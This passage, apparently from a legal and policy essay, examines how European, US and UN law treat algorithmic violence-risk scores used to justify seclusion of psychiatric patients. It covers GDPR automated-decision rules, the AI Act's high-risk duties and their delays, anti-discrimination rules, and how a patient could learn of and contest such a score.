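In Aggerholm v. Denmark (2020), the European Court of Human Rights considered a similar gap between possible and present danger. Staff had kept a psychiatric patient strapped to a bed for nearly 23 hours, and a doctor had described him during that time as calm but potentially dangerous. The court was not satisfied that the restraint had been strictly necessary for so long and found a breach of the ban on inhuman and degrading treatment. A high violence score likewise indicates potential danger.

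Under federal rules, American hospitals that take part in Medicare or Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, may seclude patients only to manage violent or self-destructive behaviour. Someone's immediate physical safety must be at stake, and staff must have determined that less restrictive measures would not work. An order for an adult lasts up to four hours, and a qualified clinician must see the patient face to face within an hour of the start. The rules forbid standing orders, so a hospital could not program its software to authorise seclusion whenever a score passes 0.7.

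These rules refer to behaviour, so a forecast of violence does not meet the test if the patient is quiet. A forecast could more easily influence the judgement that milder measures would not work, because staff do not have to try them first. A doctor who has been told a patient's risk score is 0.72 may conclude too quickly that talking is pointless.

### When the score itself is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, but an automated decision that uses health data needs either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects the person's rights. If a doctor signs the seclusion order, Article 22 seems not to apply.

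In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice weakened that defence. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but not the weights, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score, because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it without knowing how it was calculated.

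The court's test concerns how much the score influences the outcome. The hospital could reasonably argue that the gap that worried the court does not exist on its ward, because it both runs the model and acts on the result, but that probably would not be decisive. In SCHUFA, the German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If ward staff accepted flags at the rates in the nurse experiment described earlier, they would follow about 111 of the 212 flags in the 2% example, or roughly half. A ward whose protocol prescribed seclusion above a certain score would be much closer to SCHUFA.

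A hospital's record of how often doctors override the score could therefore become evidence in court. If doctors order seclusion after nearly every high score and rarely without one, a court could find that the score determines the decision. The hospital would then need consent, which a patient facing seclusion can hardly give freely, or a law that authorises such decisions.

### Is the model a high-risk system?

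The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers its output from its input. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this year's reform left that wording unchanged. The definition covers the record-based model but not a six-item checklist that a nurse adds up on paper.

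Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software can qualify as high-risk through product safety law if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of one, under an EU safety law that the Act lists, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product. Medical devices remained on the list after the reform, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment.

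Whether a violence score is a medical device depends largely on its maker's stated purpose. A tool for monitoring acute psychosis probably is one, but a tool sold to keep staff safe may not be, because violence is not a disease. The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture regards restraint as a security measure, a view that protects patients from force presented as treatment. However, a maker could use this view to argue that software for managing violence has no medical purpose and so is not covered by medical device rules.

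EU law exempts many devices from outside assessment if a hospital makes and uses them itself, which could also take models like the Danish and Dutch ones out of the high-risk category.

If the score is part of a larger medical device, the hospital or maker has less room to argue that it is not a safety component. The Commission's draft counts false positives and false negatives as malfunctions, and serious psychological trauma as harm to health. A score that leads to wrongful seclusion could therefore be a safety component even if its maker calls it a convenience.

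A system can also be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use. The annex covers filtering job applications, deciding eligibility for public healthcare, triaging emergency patients and assessing the risk of offending for law enforcement, but it does not mention psychiatric coercion. A score that a hospital used to refuse someone a service might qualify, but the score in the seclusion case apparently does not. Software that influences seclusion decisions is therefore high-risk only if it is a regulated product.

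### What the maker and the hospital must do

If the model is high-risk, its maker must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and ignore or reverse a result. For the patient who scored 0.72, this should mean the doctor knows what the number measures and how often flags at that level are wrong.

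According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the EU AI Act requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. It must immediately report any serious incident it identifies. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of fundamental rights, so an unlawful seclusion caused by the score could qualify, even without physical injury.

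Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts too much of the responsibility for automation bias on makers, although design and working conditions both contribute to it. They also question whether requiring awareness of the bias is enough. A doctor can know about automation bias and still sign a coercion order without seeing the patient, which Article 14 does not forbid. For remote biometric identification, the same article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act could have required a similar check before staff use force after a violence flag.

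### Which duties apply now

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. One stated reason is that technical standards were missing. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

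The delay may last longer for models already in use. If a maker has lawfully put one unit of a model into service before the relevant date, further units of the same type stay exempt until the design changes significantly. If new training data don't count as a significant design change, a model trained on old restraint records could stay outside the high-risk rules for years, even if a hospital retrains it every year. The original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals.

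The duties themselves could also become narrower. The 2026 law requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where equivalent product rules can replace parts of the AI Act. The Commission can limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26. The European Commission's separate *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move medical devices to a part of the list where most of the Act does not apply directly. If legislators adopt it, the oversight rules for such devices would have to come from medical device law.

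Some weaker rules already apply. Hospitals must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they need not guarantee any level of knowledge. A new provision also allows hospitals to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A German hospital could use this provision to repeat the Toronto audit, but is not required to.

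### The ban on predicting crime

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a criminal offence. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime.

The ban probably does not apply to general wards, even though assaulting a nurse is usually an offence and a record-based model profiles patients in the legal sense. On these wards, the model predicts incidents, many of them not crimes, so that staff can plan care. Its inputs usually include the patient's recent behaviour, and a doctor makes a separate assessment before ordering seclusion.

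Forensic psychiatry comes closer to the ban because forensic hospitals often want to predict whether a patient will commit a new offence if released. The Act's definition of a law enforcement authority includes bodies that carry out criminal penalties and prevent threats to public security. A German forensic hospital could argue that it holds its patients under a preventive measure, which is legally not a penalty. That may keep the hospital outside the definition, but the wording of the ban does not limit it to law enforcement.

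The word "solely" matters more. A hospital would risk breaking the ban if it refused release because of a score calculated from age, diagnosis and past convictions, without examining the patient. It probably would not if clinicians examined him and used the score as one piece of evidence. The exception would not help a hospital that relied on the score alone, because it covers establishing someone's part in a past offence, not predicting a future one. In forensic hospitals, the ban therefore in effect mainly requires a real clinical assessment.

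### American rules on software and discrimination

A 2016 American statute exempts decision-support software from medical device regulation if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. A list of observed behaviours could meet that condition more easily than a model that turns notes into hundreds of numbers. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration relaxed its guidance for some software that gives a single recommendation. Software for time-critical decisions, such as whether to order immediate seclusion, generally still fails the condition because clinicians have no time to review the basis for its recommendations. The maker of a score used for seclusion could still argue, as in Europe, that it is not a medical device because predicting violence is not a medical purpose.

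A 2024 US federal rule on discrimination in healthcare is broader than the AI Act in one respect, because it covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, including paper checklists. Since May 2025, hospitals that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age, disability or similar traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Most record-based models use age, and a psychiatric diagnosis is closely tied to disability, so this duty would probably apply to them.

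The rule is weaker against indirect bias. Arriving with police and having unstable housing, which were associated with false alarms in Toronto, do not directly measure race. The general ban on discrimination still applies to a model that uses these inputs, but the specific duty to look for risky inputs may not.

Disability law adds a requirement that fits the seclusion case. Before a hospital excludes a disabled person from a service as a "direct threat", it must assess that individual using current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence. It must consider how likely and how severe the harm is, and whether a reasonable change would reduce the risk. The score could be evidence of likelihood but could not replace the rest of the assessment.

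Federal certification rules have also required suppliers of electronic records to give hospitals, though not patients, information about the predictive tools they provide, such as the training data and fairness tests. The government proposed dropping much of this requirement in December 2025.

### The case for ending coercion

All these rules assume that the hospital may sometimes use force. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) provides that disability "shall in no case justify a deprivation of liberty". The committee that oversees the treaty interpreted this in its 2015 guidelines as ruling out detention based on a perceived danger to oneself or others when that danger is tied to an impairment or diagnosis. Under the guidelines, a person with a disability who commits an offence should face the ordinary criminal process, with the same safeguards as everyone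 else.

On this view, even a perfectly accurate and carefully reviewed score would only help the hospital discriminate more efficiently, because the general population is not scored for risk and detained if the score is high. The committee's objection would not obviously extend to a tool that leads only to offers of help, if patients can refuse without consequences. Nor would it apply to a model that identifies bad ward conditions, such as the Australian one that predicted coercion on each unit from the unit's incidents and surroundings.

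Others who argue from human rights do not go that far. *Human control of technology* argues that important mental health decisions made with algorithms must remain subject to human control and review. Gooding and Maker (2024) discuss the legal scholar Bernadette McSherry in *The Digital Turn in Mental Health and Disability Law*. She thinks that using risk tools to justify indefinite preventive detention clearly violates the right to liberty, but she regards structured professional judgement as the "least worst" option available at present.

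Gooding and Maker also report the argument that risk tools could free people. In a simulation with New York data, a machine-learning tool would have released 42% more arrested people than cash bail did. The closest psychiatric parallel is the Rotterdam trial, in which seclusions became shorter when nurses scored patients daily. The committee would still object that those patients should not have been secluded at all.

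Many states reject the committee's reading. When Australia ratified the treaty, it declared its understanding that the treaty allows compulsory treatment as a last resort, with safeguards. The Human Rights Committee, a different UN body, accepts involuntary hospitalisation as a last resort to prevent serious harm. In Rooman v. Belgium (2019), the European Court of Human Rights noted that its own convention does not ban detention based on impairment.

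Clinicians also make the practical objection that staff have to stop a psychotic patient who is hitting someone, and that if hospitals could not hold him afterwards, the police would probably have to. Abolitionists can reply that the ordinary law of self-defence already permits people to stop an attack, without a special power over psychiatric patients. That reply is weaker for the hours after the attack, when the patient may still be dangerous and too ill to understand why.

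This is a serious reply when the danger is present, but it does little to justify coercion based on a forecast. States and clinicians justify last-resort coercion by pointing to an emergency that staff can see. A patient who has a score of 0.72 but has done nothing since the handover presents no such emergency, so both sides should agree that secluding him was wrong.

### How the patient could find out and object

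The patient may never hear about the score, because staff discussed it at a meeting he did not attend. Under the GDPR he can ask for a copy of his personal data, which includes the score, but the hospital normally has a month to reply, and the seclusion will be over by then. German law also lets a hospital withhold parts of a record for serious therapeutic reasons.

An explanation of the score is harder to get. The GDPR clearly grants a right to meaningful information about a system's logic for automated decisions under Article 22, so the patient could use this right if staff drew strongly on the score. In a 2025 case about a refused mobile phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice held that the explanation must describe intelligibly how the system used the person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The hospital might have to tell him, for example, that the words "police" and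 "angry" raised his score and what it would have been without them.

The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, but it covers only uses listed in Annex III, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, which AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, reads as a reference to the GDPR. The hospital's duty to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system is also limited to Annex III uses. If the model is high-risk only as a medical device, the AI Act therefore entitles the patient to neither the explanation nor the notice.

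A patient can demand an explanation of the score if the doctor merely followed it, but may not be able to if the doctor considered it alongside other evidence, even though the score could have changed the decision.

| Law | What he can learn | How he can object |
|---|---|---|
| German mental health and procedural law | The reasons for the seclusion | Ask a court to review the measure |
| GDPR | The score, and its logic if staff drew strongly on it | Have false entries corrected, object to the scoring, complain to the data protection authority |
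| AI Act, if the model is high-risk only as a medical device | Nothing directly | Complain to the market surveillance authority |
| US privacy and discrimination law | Records used to make decisions about him, probably including the score | Request an amendment, file a civil rights complaint |

Patients can contest the model most directly through their right to object to the scoring. A public hospital that processes data to perform a public task must stop processing a patient's data if the patient objects on grounds relating to their own situation, unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The hospital would probably cite staff safety, and would then have to show that the model contributes to it. This is difficult because no trial has shown that a record-based model reduces violence.

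A patient can challenge the seclusion itself without knowing about the score. The hospital has to show a present danger and the lack of a milder alternative, and if its only evidence is that morning's score, its case fails. But a court can recognise this only if the file gives the real reasons for the seclusion. A doctor who was swayed by the score can write "tense, threatening manner" on the order and leave the score out. Hospitals could prevent this by requiring each seclusion order to state the latest score, who saw it, and what the patient was doing when the doctor examined him.
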